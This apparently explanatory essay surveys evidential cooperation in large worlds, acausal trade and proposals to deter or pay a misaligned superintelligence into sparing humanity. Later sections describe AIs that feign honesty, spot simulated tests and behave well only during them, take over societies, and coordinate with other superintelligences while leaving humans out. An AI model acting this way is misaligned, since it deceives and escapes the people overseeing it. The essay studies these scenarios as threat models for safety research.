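An agent who is certain that everyone shares her values has nobody to trade with. Even without that certainty, the gains from trade shrink as each side becomes more convinced that its own values are the common ones. This can easily happen, because an agent may reasonably take her own values as evidence that such values are widespread.

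The gains from cooperation can shrink quickly as agents come to think the other type is rarer. Suppose each type gets square-root returns, so that four times the resources do only twice as much good. If all agents think the two types are equally common, the best even-handed compromise is for everyone to split her resources equally between the two sets of values. Each type then expects to do about 41% better than without cooperation. If each agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that another agent is of the other type, the best compromise is for everyone to give away a tenth of her resources, and the expected gain is about 5%. If the chance is one in ten, the expected gain is about 0.6%.

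Treutlein adopts the name "double decrease" for this pattern. Each agent gives less because she thinks the other type is rarer, and she also expects to receive gifts from fewer agents. With logarithmic returns, the gains fall more slowly because even a small gift greatly benefits values that would otherwise get almost nothing.

The model also has some problems that the simple condition leaves out. Under the Nash solution, a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving and compromising among themselves. Two parties who cooperate can even leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists if the agents' contributions simply add up and any who leave expect the rest to choose, from the responses that are efficient for the rest, the one that is worst for those who left. If the rest instead pursue only their own values, there may be no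 stable compromise.

It is also unclear what the disagreement point is when the agents never actually bargain. The fact that they reason similarly does little to narrow the choice of compromise. Treutlein uses the concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's act is the best available given what it implies about everyone else's. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one, but so is any compromise that leaves every type better off than if all had acted alone. Agents could therefore agree that cooperation is rational and still pursue different compromises, and each would then gain less than calculated.

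### What ECL would ask of people today

A person without a superintelligence to use can do little for a distant civilisation. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden considers what the argument would change in the meantime for people with universe-wide values. By his definition, people with these values would care mostly about distant places if they could affect them enough. He thinks many people hold such values in part, and that the advice applies to that part. He calls the work speculative and is not particularly confident of any single claim.

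Finnveden mainly recommends caring more about other people's universe-wide values. Suppose two groups want to improve the far future, one mainly by creating as much good as possible and the other mainly by preventing suffering. If a member of the first group does the second a favour, this is evidence that distant members of the second group do favours for the first. Finnveden therefore thinks both groups should look for ways to help each other that require little sacrifice, and avoid projects that do the other serious harm. He also thinks that when choosing their work, they should give somewhat more weight to what they are good at and somewhat less to which cause they prefer.

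He estimates that his choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people who don't share his values as about people who do, and concludes that he should care at least 10% as much about those people's values as about his own. The correlations in the worked example above, 0.02 and 0.2, have the same ratio, and helping was worthwhile only if it did more than ten times as much good as the helper gave up.

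This argument does not apply well to most political and commercial rivalries. Finnveden doubts that it has much bearing on competition between AI companies or between the United States and China, because he does not see these mainly as contests between universe-wide values.

ECL also slightly weakens the case for preventing human extinction from causes other than AI, such as a pandemic. If humans died out, aliens would eventually settle some of the space that humans would have used, and ECL gives people some reason to value this. Finnveden estimates that aliens would never reach about a third of the space humans would reach first. He also puts the chance that intelligent life would not evolve again on Earth at perhaps one in three. Multiplying these leaves about a tenth of the space empty on average. Someone who went from caring nothing about alien values to caring about them as much as her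 own would therefore value preventing extinction at most ten times less.

He doesn't think ECL goes that far. He would be surprised if it recommended giving random alien values more than half the weight of our own, so he thinks this work is unlikely to lose more than half its value. The change in priorities may be smaller still, because ECL might also make it less important to prevent an AI takeover, the main alternative for people concerned with the far future.

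Finnveden also suggests giving more attention to concerns that many species are likely to share. Some people's idea of a good future is complicated and specific to humans, while their objection to suffering may be much more common across the universe. If ten times as many agents shared someone's view of suffering as shared her view of a good future, but her choices correlated half as strongly with the choices of those agents, work against suffering would become five times as valuable to her. The figure of ten is only illustrative, and Finnveden says he has thought about this suggestion less than any of the others.

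He thinks ECL makes it 1.5 to 10 times more valuable to influence how a future AI treats alien civilisations, which is the largest change he proposes. The effects on ordinary choices are mostly modest, and many amount to being more cooperative with people one disagrees with, which also has ordinary causal benefits.

### Correlations that are weak or lopsided

ECL has received little outside criticism. Nguyen and colleagues knew of no public critique when they wrote, and most of the objections below come from people sympathetic to the idea. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where some of the research took place, says in its *Overview* of that research that ECL is not currently one of its priorities.

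Oesterheld accepts that a human decision is only weak evidence of what most agents in other galaxies will do, far weaker than in the thought experiments. Perhaps 99.99% of agents have never considered the question and don't correlate with us at all. But if a billion agents do correlate with us, and our helping makes each of them 1% more likely to help, we should expect ten million more helpers. As long as the correlations are largely independent of one another, the total effect can be close to certain even though the effect on each agent is tiny.

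Oesterheld thinks it is implausible that, on average, our cooperating would be evidence against others cooperating. If we learned that one randomly chosen civilisation had cooperated, we would normally raise our estimate of how many others do. Nor can many civilisations all be negatively correlated with one another as strongly as they can be positively correlated. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

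Having a large number of agents is a good answer to the worry that each correlation is weak, but it doesn't change *rA*/*rB*. If our choices are much better evidence about agents who share our values than about those who don't, the benefits we receive must be very large to justify helping, and if our choices are no evidence about the second group, helping is never justified.

There is some reason to expect a large gap. The agents who correlate most strongly with a person are near-copies of her, perhaps in other branches of reality if the many-worlds interpretation is right. Near-copies want nearly the same things she does, so she has much influence over them but almost nothing to trade with them. Nguyen and colleagues note a related difficulty, that the agents most able to help us may be very unlike us.

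Finnveden replies that the argument for ECL is much the same whatever one values. A person who wants to prevent suffering and a person who wants to create happiness go through the same steps, so either one's decision should be evidence about the other's. But he also sees a reason for doubt, because a person's choice may be the strongest evidence about people who feel as she does about such arguments in similar situations, and sharing her values may make people more likely to feel that way. His estimate of at least 10% is a judgement about how these two considerations balance.

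Nguyen and colleagues describe the size of the ratio as highly contested. Linh Chi Nguyen thinks it is favourable enough for ECL to matter, but she and her co-authors take no joint position. Nobody has a way to measure it, and studying agents on Earth is of limited help because we can't observe any that evolved separately. The problem is even harder for a follower of FDT, because only shared reasoning counts.

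### Influence that cannot be used

Nguyen and colleagues also warn that people may be able to use only a small fraction of their acausal influence. This influence depends on particular decisions, and two civilisations can be very alike yet never face corresponding choices. For example, a developer with a few spare months and an alien government dividing up a star system have no shared set of options in which one is to cooperate.

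The proposed solution is to describe the choices more abstractly. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, three agents reason very similarly but have different actions available, and one can give money away only by clapping her hands. She can still see her choice as one between keeping and giving, and expect the others to see theirs that way. Civilisations might likewise all face the question of whether to commit to helping others who reason as they do, even if they would carry out that commitment in different ways. This seems plausible for agents who have thought about ECL specifically, but it depends on their settling on similar descriptions. Some unpublished work argues that agents' options differ enough to make ECL irrelevant.

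Knowledge can remove influence as well. Finnveden notes that under EDT, people can influence only what they have not yet learned. In an example from Oesterheld, players stand in a long line, and each can either give the next player $5 or keep $2. If none of them knows her place, each has reason to give, because there is probably someone in front of her who reasons the same way. If they know their places, the first player knows that nobody is in front of her, so she keeps the $2. The second player can work this out, so she keeps hers too, and so does everyone after her. Players who follow UDT would give even if they knew their places.

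A civilisation that learns how powerful it is, or how others have behaved, could be in the first player's position, and it might be among those best able to help us.

Such losses cancel out in the helping condition if they affect both groups equally. They are more likely to be unequal, because the agents whose decisions and knowledge most resemble ours probably also share our values more often. Suppose a person can use half her influence over agents with her own values and only a tenth of her influence over the rest. In the earlier example, *rA* then falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and *rB* from 0.02 to 0.002, so *b* must exceed fifty times *c* rather than ten times *c*.

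### Helping agents whose values are unknown

To help distant agents, we need some idea of what they want. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a future designed around all but one of them could be worthless. In his example, a mind that shared all our values but never got bored might fill the universe with repetitions of a single perfect experience. If alien values are equally fragile, an attempt to satisfy them could easily achieve nothing.

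Nguyen and colleagues explain that this problem matters even if other civilisations are good at helping us. If we predictably fail to benefit others, they gain nothing from a policy of cooperating with agents like us. Misdirected help also reduces *b*, the benefit our values actually receive. If help reached its target only one time in ten, then with the original correlations the help an agent intended to give would have to be worth more than a hundred times its cost for cooperation to be worthwhile.

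Oesterheld answers that we need only a usable picture of others' values. People often help one another without being able to describe their own values precisely, and the study of evolution may give clues about what evolved species tend to care about. Nguyen and colleagues offer safer guesses, such as that most agents who think about ECL would want more resources and more opportunities to trade. These guesses support being generally cooperative, but they are too vague to guide decisions about which distant projects to fund. Oesterheld and Nguyen's group both expect better-informed successors to provide most of the detailed help.

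### Broken promises to early AIs

Redwood Research's proposal to pay early AIs for their cooperation has led to a dispute about what ECL implies. Redwood suggested that breaking our promises to these AIs would "decorrelate" humanity from civilisations that keep theirs, and make those civilisations less willing to trade with us.

A reader objected that a civilisation can't make its choices independent of those of similar civilisations. If we break our promises, we learn that similar civilisations probably break theirs too. Whether this is bad news depends on whether keeping those promises would promote our values. The reader thought the news would be bad if keeping promises across many worlds somehow made early AIs more willing to deal, but was unsure that it would.

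The objection is right about how ECL works. Distant civilisations cannot observe our conduct, so they can't respond to it by withdrawing their cooperation. They could respond to a prediction of our conduct, but that would be acausal trade rather than ECL.

Breaking a promise to our AIs could still be evidence that other civilisations break theirs. If early AIs elsewhere have some idea of how civilisations like theirs behave, widespread promise-breaking would give them less reason to cooperate, and more of those civilisations might lose control of their AIs. That matters to us if we care about what happens to those civilisations or if they would have helped our values. The reader also mentioned a different reason for treating early AIs well. In some worlds, the agents in power may have values unlike ours while their early AIs have values like ours, and our kindness to our own AIs would be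 evidence that those AIs are treated kindly too. But that reason would apply whether or not our AIs had kept their side of a bargain, so it supports treating them well in general more than it supports keeping our promises to them.

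## Whether human choices tell us anything about a superintelligence's choices

The distant agents who could do the most for our values are probably superintelligences. ECL gives a person today a reason to cooperate with them only if her choice is evidence about theirs. They must also see their own choices as evidence about people like her, or they would have no reason to help.

If a distant civilisation keeps control of its AI, the AI will do roughly what its makers want. Those makers once faced choices like ours, so a developer on Earth who makes her system considerate gains some evidence that they did the same. Her choice then needs to correlate only with the choices of other evolved beings, not with those of a superintelligence.

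A misaligned AI is a harder case, because its makers' intentions no longer determine what it does. Suppose such an AI, far beyond our reach, wants only to make paperclips. ECL would work here only if a decision on Earth to devote a few resources to paperclips were evidence that the AI devotes a few of its own to human happiness.

### How the two choices differ

Finnveden considers cooperation with misaligned AIs more speculative than cooperation with evolved aliens, because the AIs' minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours.

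A person's choice and an AI's choice can be correlated even if they have different kinds of minds. Two calculators of different makes give the same answer to the same sum, and a person and an AI could likewise work through the same argument for cooperation. But the AI may never do so, because it might follow causal decision theory or care only about its own region of space. In that case, a person's decision to cooperate gives no evidence about what the AI will do.

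A person's choices could even correlate better with AIs' choices than with other people's. Finnveden, in *Asymmetric ECL*, imagines someone who follows EDT and believes that many AIs do too, but that almost nobody did before advanced AI. She might have more influence over the average AI than over the average person. But the AIs would doubt that their choices were evidence about the choices of a population that mostly doesn't follow EDT.

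Differences in knowledge also weaken the correlation. A person who accepts ECL today relies on an unfinished argument and guesses most of the numbers, while a superintelligence may have a complete theory. If there is a correct answer, both might reach it, as a child counting on her fingers and a calculator can agree on 7 + 5. But if the child often makes mistakes, her answer is poor evidence of the calculator's. Finnveden leaves open whether a rough attempt at a cooperative procedure is evidence that others use far more advanced versions, and whether sophisticated agents would change the procedure after thinking about it.

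The tickle defence raises a further difficulty. If a person's choice correlates with an AI's because both recognise a good argument, her evidence about the AI comes from finding the argument convincing. Once she has noticed that she is convinced, she may learn nothing more about the AI by going on to help.

Weak civilisations can hope for help from stronger ones, but a superintelligence that knows it is among the strongest has little such hope, like the player at the front of Oesterheld's line. Generosity among weak civilisations is therefore limited evidence that strong ones would be generous.

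The two sides also have different options, so they would need an abstract description under which their choices match. Finnveden suggests treating "decide by this procedure" as an action that both can take. Under the procedure, each agent looks for a joint plan that gives every participant something to do. Each participant must expect to do better under the plan than by simply pursuing her own values, given how much her following the procedure raises the chance that others follow it. The same procedure could then lead the developer to adjust her system's training and the AI to leave a star alone.

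To use this procedure, each agent must estimate what the others want, what they can do and how strongly they think the agents' choices correlate. A superintelligence might estimate these things well for humans, but humans know little about them in the case of a superintelligence, so the humans' plan may be nothing like the superintelligence's.

### Estimates of the correlation

The main argument for a substantial correlation is again that the reasoning behind ECL is much the same for everyone, which would include AIs. Even so, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden judges the case for cooperating with misaligned AIs to be weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved civilisations that have not yet built advanced AI. He compares the two cases further in *Are our choices analogous to AI choices?* and says he might, on reflection,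 find them equally reasonable.

Finnveden gives numbers only for evolved civilisations with universe-wide values. He guesses that, without ECL, he would value a benefit to a random one of these civilisations at 18% of an equal benefit to his own values, because their values partly overlap with his. He also guesses that our choices correlate a third as strongly with civilisations that don't share our values as with those that do. ECL then adds a third of the remaining 82%, bringing the total to about 45%. He calls the numbers terrible and offers them only to show how one might approach the question.

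This calculation assumes that our choices don't correlate with those of misaligned AIs. Finnveden thinks including these AIs would at most double the value of making Earth's AI treat other civilisations well. He doesn't expect misaligned AIs to control many more civilisations than evolved values do, and he sees less reason to cooperate with them. He would be surprised if ECL implied that we should give either random AI values or alien values more than half the weight of our own.

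DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AIs, and thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't.

Someone unsure how strong these correlations are might act as if they were strong, because her choice would matter more if they were. A reader of Finnveden's essay points out that this wager supports only the view that we correlate with agents who are not exact copies of us. Those agents might still share our values, and if they do, following the wager means doing what we would have done anyway.

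### When the parties are unequal

Suppose a person's choice is a hundredth as correlated with a distant AI's choice as with the choices of people who share her values. If there are as many such AIs as people who share her values, then under the helping condition the AI's help must be worth more than a hundred times what she gives up. That seems easy for a superintelligence, which could devote a whole star to her values in return for a month of her work.

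But the AI must satisfy its own condition too. Finnveden illustrates both conditions with a game in which Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum he likes. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing, and each thinks that following a shared procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. If the procedure is for Bob to send $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, or about $0.17, and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, also about $0.17. Alice expects to gain only if Bob sends more than $2, and Bob only if he sends less than $2.50.

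In a large world, each party must also count the cost to others who share its values, as in the original helping condition. Let a party's relative correlation be how strongly its choice correlates with the other group's choices, divided by how strongly it correlates with the choices of its own group. Let its leverage be how much it benefits the other's values for each unit that it gives up of its own. If at least one side can adjust the size of its help, some deal benefits both whenever

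(human relative correlation) × (AI relative correlation) × (human leverage) × (AI leverage) > 1.

In Finnveden's example, one group of agents wants paperclips and another wants staples. The first can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, and the second can make one paperclip by giving up one staple. An agent's choice to cooperate raises the chance that others cooperate by 20 percentage points in its own group and by 10 in the other. The effect on the other group is half as large in both cases, so the product is ½ × ½ × 6 × 1 = 1.5. Both groups can gain because this is greater than 1.

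The number of agents on each side doesn't matter, because the two sides can adjust how much they help to make up for it. But this requires them to agree on the numbers, and they may not, because each might treat its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common.

If both relative correlations are a hundredth, the product of the two leverages must exceed 10,000. The AI's greater resources don't change this requirement, because a larger gift requires a proportionally larger return. For example, if the AI gives up a star that it could have turned into paperclips, then at a hundredfold discount it needs more than a hundred stars' worth of paperclips in return.

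A person today could provide so much only by affecting how Earth's own superintelligence uses its resources. If her work had a one-in-a-million chance of turning a galaxy of 100 billion stars into paperclips, it would be worth 100,000 stars to the AI on average. But if those stars would otherwise have served human values, her work would also take an average of 100,000 stars away from those values, so her leverage would be about 1.

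High leverage requires one side to value something much more than the other side loses by providing it. An AI with more resources than it can put to much use would lose little by giving up a star. Even an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might lose little by sparing its makers. Suppose people with universe-wide values think saving one civilisation like ours is worth as much as putting a million stars to ordinary good use, and suppose the AI would have to give up one star to spare it. The AI's leverage is then a million, and a deal is possible even if human leverage is 1 and both relative correlations are a hundredth.

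This depends heavily on what people value, and it leaves out other partners the AI might prefer to deal with. Finnveden describes a game in which two players can each press a button that costs the presser $1, takes $1 from a third player and gives $3 to the presser's partner. When both press, each gains $2 and the third player loses $2. The third player has a button that costs him $1 and gives each of the others $1. If all three press, their combined gain is $3, which is too little to give the first two at least $2 each without leaving the third worse off than at the start. The first two therefore do better without him. Superintelligences that correlate strongly with one another might likewise have little reason to include us.

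### What a superintelligence already knows

High leverage is useless if either relative correlation is zero, and learning can bring the AI's relative correlation close to zero. Once an EDT agent has observed a fact, the fact has probability 1 whatever the agent does, so it no longer gives the agent a reason to choose one act over another.

A superintelligence built on Earth will have records of what its makers did. If it follows evidential decision theory (EDT), treating them well can't give it evidence that they were considerate, because it already knows whether they were. Our choices today might still be evidence to us about how it will behave, but nothing we did would give it this kind of reason to treat us well.

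A distant superintelligence can't observe us, but it might infer a great deal about us. It has the history of its makers, and it could study how intelligent species evolve or simulate typical early civilisations. If it became certain that between 30% and 31% of early civilisations help misaligned AIs, its own choice could move its estimate of that share by at most one percentage point.

A superintelligence would probably learn less about other superintelligences than about early civilisations, because simpler minds are easier to model than minds like its own. This imbalance makes a deal much harder. Suppose the relative correlation starts at a tenth on each side, so the product of the two leverages must exceed 100. If the AI then learns so much about early civilisations that its choice becomes a thousand times weaker as evidence about them, while its uncertainty about other AIs stays the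 same, the product must exceed 100,000.

The explainer *evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* observes that learning about a partner seems good for acausal trade but bad for ECL, and tentatively suggests that the two involve learning different kinds of things. Learning how another agent reasons can reveal a correlation that one had missed, but once one knows what the agent has decided, one's own choice provides no further evidence about that decision. A superintelligence that studied early civilisations closely would probably learn both how they reasoned and what they decided.

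Updateless decision theory (UDT) may solve this problem, because a UDT agent could still help early civilisations after learning how they behave. But it is unclear how early a state of knowledge the agent should reason from. An AI trained on its makers' records may never have been an agent without that knowledge, in which case it would have to reason from an imagined state of ignorance. Finnveden notes that under every decision theory formalised so far, new information can leave an agent worse off.

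### Whether it would have any reason to repay us

Some people hope that a misaligned superintelligence following FDT would leave humanity a few stars, much as an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Sceptics, including some who accept FDT, reply that such an agent cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. If the predictor filled the opaque box regardless of her prediction, an FDT agent would take both boxes. It would also defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because its decision cannot affect the rock.

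The sceptics think humans will be in much the same position as the rock. Suppose people have safely confined a misaligned AI and will release it only if they expect a good share of the future. They study it and estimate a 50% chance that it would give them half the universe. That averages out to 25% of the universe, which is more than they expect from the next AI someone builds, so they release it. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them. Keeping the bargain therefore didn't make the AI's release more likely, and breaking it gives the AI the whole universe instead of half.

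The bargain would be worth keeping only if humans could tell which AIs would keep it. An honest AI would want humans to recognise its honesty, but a treacherous one would want to seem honest too. The treacherous AI might design its mind so that another superintelligence could verify its promises but humans could not. It could then betray humans without losing the trust of other superintelligences. The sceptics add that people who understood an AI well enough to detect this could probably build an aligned one instead. An institution worried about its competitors might also release the AI regardless of what anyone had concluded about it.

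One reply is that humans could ask for very little. A sceptic puts a star system at roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within the AI's reach. If the AI's release depended on sparing one, it would gain almost everything else in return, so it should spare the star system if there is even a 10⁻²⁴ chance that the humans' decision depended on its own. The sceptic thinks a superintelligence could rule out even that chance. It would need to be as confident as someone betting that a coin won't land heads 80 times in a row, but it could study the humans and find that they had never examined the relevant part of its mind. It might find it harder to be that confident about which decision theory is correct. But doubts that small could justify almost any use of the star system, and most of those uses would do nothing for humans.

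Humanity might also survive because someone else wants it to. Finnveden suggests that an AI sympathetic to ECL might leave humans a utopia the size of the solar system if some distant agents care specifically about preserving civilisations that have not yet built advanced AI, and prefer this to other uses of the same resources. The sceptics answer that such agents could usually do more good where aligned AIs already hold power. They think it more likely that the AI would store records of human minds and sell them to friendly aliens it met in space, which would be ordinary trade. In either case the AI would be responding to what others want, and our own choices might make no difference.

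A more radical reply is that a UDT agent might choose its policy as if it did not yet know its own values. It might then leave something for humans because, for all it knew, it could have turned out to have human values. One person considers this the most plausible way for UDT to lead to good treatment of humans, but also says the idea could be crazy. An AI that already knows what it wants has no obvious reason to choose this way, and one that did might treat humans well regardless of what they had done.

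The sceptics' objection has less force against ECL, which doesn't require humans to read an AI's mind. A distant AI could help human values because doing so is evidence that distant people help its values, even if those people can't tell whether it would. But that evidence exists only if people's choices depend on such reasoning. People who build AI under commercial pressure, and would do so whatever they thought of ECL, do resemble the rock. A superintelligence could help only the values of people who reason this way, but if they are few and can do little for it, it has reason to help only a little in return.

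## Bargains that rest on prediction and simulation

In ECL, each agent treats her own choice as evidence about choices that others make without knowing anything about hers. In acausal trade, each side also predicts what the other will do and makes its help conditional on that prediction, so the partners don't have to think alike.

An agent that wants to trade in this way must first infer that a suitable partner probably exists. It then predicts the partner's policy and helps only if it expects the partner to help in return. Suppose one AI wants gold but controls a region rich in iron, while a distant AI wants iron but controls a region rich in gold. Each can produce one tonne of what it wants or ten tonnes of what the other wants. If the first AI thinks there is a 30% chance that such a partner exists and will reward its help, it expects three tonnes of gold from trading and one from refusing.

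The partner acts on a prediction of what the first AI will finally do. If the first AI were to cheat by changing its mind at the last moment and producing gold for itself, a good enough prediction would include that change, and the trade would fail. The trade also fails if one side can't predict the other or has nothing the other wants.

### Programs that read each other's code

Logicians have shown that both sides can end up helping even when each helps only if the other does, an arrangement that seems circular. Their result applies to computer programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code first.

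The simplest such program cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies will cooperate, and nobody can exploit either of them. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if someone adds a comment to one copy, the two will defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. A program could instead simulate its opponent and do whatever the opponent does. However, if the opponent works the same way, each must simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

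*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that avoids the endless simulation by looking for a proof instead. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof never prove anything false, no opponent can defect against FairBot and still get its cooperation.

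When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb settles which one occurs. If a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does.

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B has a proof, A is true.
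2. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one.
3. So if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true. The system can prove this conditional, because it follows from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Both programs find the proofs they need, and both cooperate.

A program that runs on a real computer can only check proofs up to some length, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the limit is high enough. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even use different formal systems.

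FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and copies of itself but defects against the program that always cooperates.

AI systems can already work with such programs. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a method that automatically writes cooperation proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best language models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about programs that read each other's code. The models also wrote programs that inspected an opponent's code and adapted to it. But their opponents read only the programs the models submitted, and proving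 how a whole language model will behave is far harder.

Humans can't make this kind of bargain with a superintelligence. A person has no source code to share, and if the superintelligence shared its own, she couldn't prove how such a complex mind would behave. If it is distant, the two can't exchange code. The superintelligence might still predict her accurately, but if she can't predict it in return, she can't make her help depend on what it does. She then resembles a program that always cooperates or always defects, and PrudentBot defects against both.

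### Nelson's deterrent

An aligned superintelligence could make the predictions that humans can't. Rolf Nelson used this idea in a proposal he posted in August 2007 to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. He imagined that in 2040 humans either build a friendly AI or accidentally release a rogue one, whose only goal is to calculate some number *C* to 400 decimal places. In the second case, the rogue AI is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect.

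Nelson plans to make a public promise decades in advance. If the friendly AI arrives, in about 2050 he will ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed instead, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. If the copy tries to destroy humanity, he will switch it off before it can calculate *C*. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, he will let it finish. A real rogue AI will have read the promise on the internet, and it won't know whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050.

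One objection is that the rogue AI could move first by altering itself, before it looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand threats of this kind. Any accurate copy would do the same, and the simulators would find that their threat had no effect. But they could resolve to switch off every copy that attacks humanity, whether or not it understands why. A reply in a later forum discussion addresses whether the AI should still alter itself then.

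Let *Pb* be the AI's chance of completing its calculation if it defies the threat and converts the Earth, and let *Pg* be its chance if it complies. Let *Pn* be the probability, by its own estimate, that it is not in a simulation. If it complies, its chance of success is *Pg*. If it defies the threat, it can succeed only outside a simulation, so its overall chance is *Pb* × *Pn*. Ignoring the threat therefore pays only if

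*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

If *Pb* is 0.95 and *Pg* is 0.90, *Pn* must exceed about 0.947 for the AI to do better by not complying. It should therefore comply if it thinks there is at least a 6% chance that it is in a simulation. The deterrent is this strong only because sparing humanity barely lowers the AI's chance of success. If sparing humanity cut that chance to 0.50, the AI should comply only if it put the chance that it was in a simulation above about 47%.

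*Pn* depends on what the AI believes about humans. Suppose it thinks they had a 10% chance of building a friendly AI and would certainly run one simulation if they succeeded. If the AI counts simulated and real versions of itself equally, *Pn* is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.9, and it should comply. But if it thinks there is only a 20% chance that humans would keep the promise, *Pn* rises to about 0.98 and it should defy them. Running five simulations instead of one would bring *Pn* back to 0.9.

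Extra simulations help only if the AI should judge whether it is simulated by counting simulated and real AIs. In a large world, where humans succeed in some places and fail in others, the AI can reason that it is more likely to belong to the larger group. If there is one world with a single unknown outcome, extra simulations should increase its suspicion that it is simulated only if it accepts the self-indication assumption.

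In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga described a similar predicament for a human villain, Dr. Evil, who learns that he may be a duplicate and will be tortured if he is one and doesn't give in. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let the threat deter him, though he was not entirely comfortable with that answer. Nelson discussed the case in a 2007 blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence*, and suspected that Elga would not give in himself.

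On the same page, Nelson lists ways this could go wrong. The AI might destroy the world before it considers that it could be in a simulation. Its makers might have built in the belief that its world is real, or it might have evolved to act as if it were. It might also have a basic goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, however much that hinders its other goals. Nelson thought the chance of success was small, but large enough that the attempt might be worthwhile given the stakes.

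The simulators need only draw rogue AIs at random from the kinds that humans were likely to build, so that each kind appears among the simulations about as often as it does in reality. This is a good reply to critics who also objected that humans can't simulate every rogue AI that might exist, since an AI could want to calculate any of infinitely many numbers.

A more serious limitation is that the penalty's effect depends on the AI's goal. An AI that wants to know *C* can get what it wants inside a simulation, so switching it off is a real penalty. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may not count simulated ones. It would then have no reason to comply, because nothing it did in a simulation would add to the real total.

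### Offering a reward for sparing humanity

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a related idea, "anthropic capture". An AI that suspects it is in a simulation might restrain itself to please whoever may be running the simulation, even if no one has promised it anything. But the AI would have to guess what the simulators want and what they would give in return.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that if humans build an aligned superintelligence and spread through space, they should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators check whether it spares the people there. If it does, they give it ten planets in the real universe, which it can use as it likes, for example to make paperclips, as long as it doesn't torture anyone.

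To earn the planets, the AI must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also alter itself so that it and its successors will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to make this change before it becomes much more intelligent or seriously tries to find out whether its world is real. A real AI that followed the same reasoning would then keep sparing humans even after it became sure it had never been in a simulation.

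The order of events matters because a superintelligence might be able to spot a fake world. An AI that could recognise a simulation could behave well only while inside it, much as some carmakers' engine software cut pollution only during emissions tests. Matolcsi thinks an advanced civilisation could easily fool an AI that had only just become able to take over. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the civilisation could use physical planets with a fake sky. Turchin argues that simulations are likely to be nested to an unknown depth, in which case an AI that exposed one fake world might still be inside another.

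An AI that refused the offer would lose the planets, but Matolcsi would normally still give it a server to run on. He intends the bargain to leave the AI better off than if nobody had simulated it. By contrast, an AI that only wants to calculate *C* gets nothing from Nelson's promise that it couldn't have got by destroying the Earth. Matolcsi's version is therefore less likely to fail against an AI with a policy of ignoring threats.

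Matolcsi proposes different rewards for different outcomes. The AI would get two planets if it permanently left only some of humanity alive, or if it killed everyone but preserved their minds and ran them in a virtual world. It would get ten extra planets for improvements to Earth that people approved of. The AI would have to guess exactly what the simulators wanted, but Matolcsi compares this to predicting which answers will earn approval in training, which AIs are good at.

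He would ask for more from an AI that cared only about its own survival. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, give it a 50% chance if it merely spared humanity, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed people needlessly.

The offer gives people little protection during the takeover itself. Matolcsi would reduce the payment in proportion to the number of people killed, but an AI competing with rivals for the whole universe would care little about losing a few planets. It would still use nuclear weapons against a country if that made its victory more likely.

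### What the winners would have to pay

An AI that follows CDT can respond to this offer because, if it is in a simulation, sparing humanity causes it to receive the planets. Suppose it wants as many paperclips as possible, each planet yields the same number, and sparing humanity means giving up one planet. Sparing humanity is then worthwhile if ten times the probability that it is in a simulation exceeds the probability that it isn't, which is true when the probability that it is in a simulation is above one in eleven. Running more simulations may raise that probability, so their number matters to such an AI.

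An AI that follows UDT would instead choose the policy that leads to the most paperclips across all the possibilities. Let *p* be the chance that humans build an aligned superintelligence, and suppose that they would then certainly pay. If the AI's policy is to spare humanity, it gives up one planet with probability 1 − *p* and receives the total payment with probability *p*. This policy is therefore better only if the total payment exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p* planets. For this AI, a million simulations with a payment of ten planets each are no better than one simulation with a payment of ten million planets.

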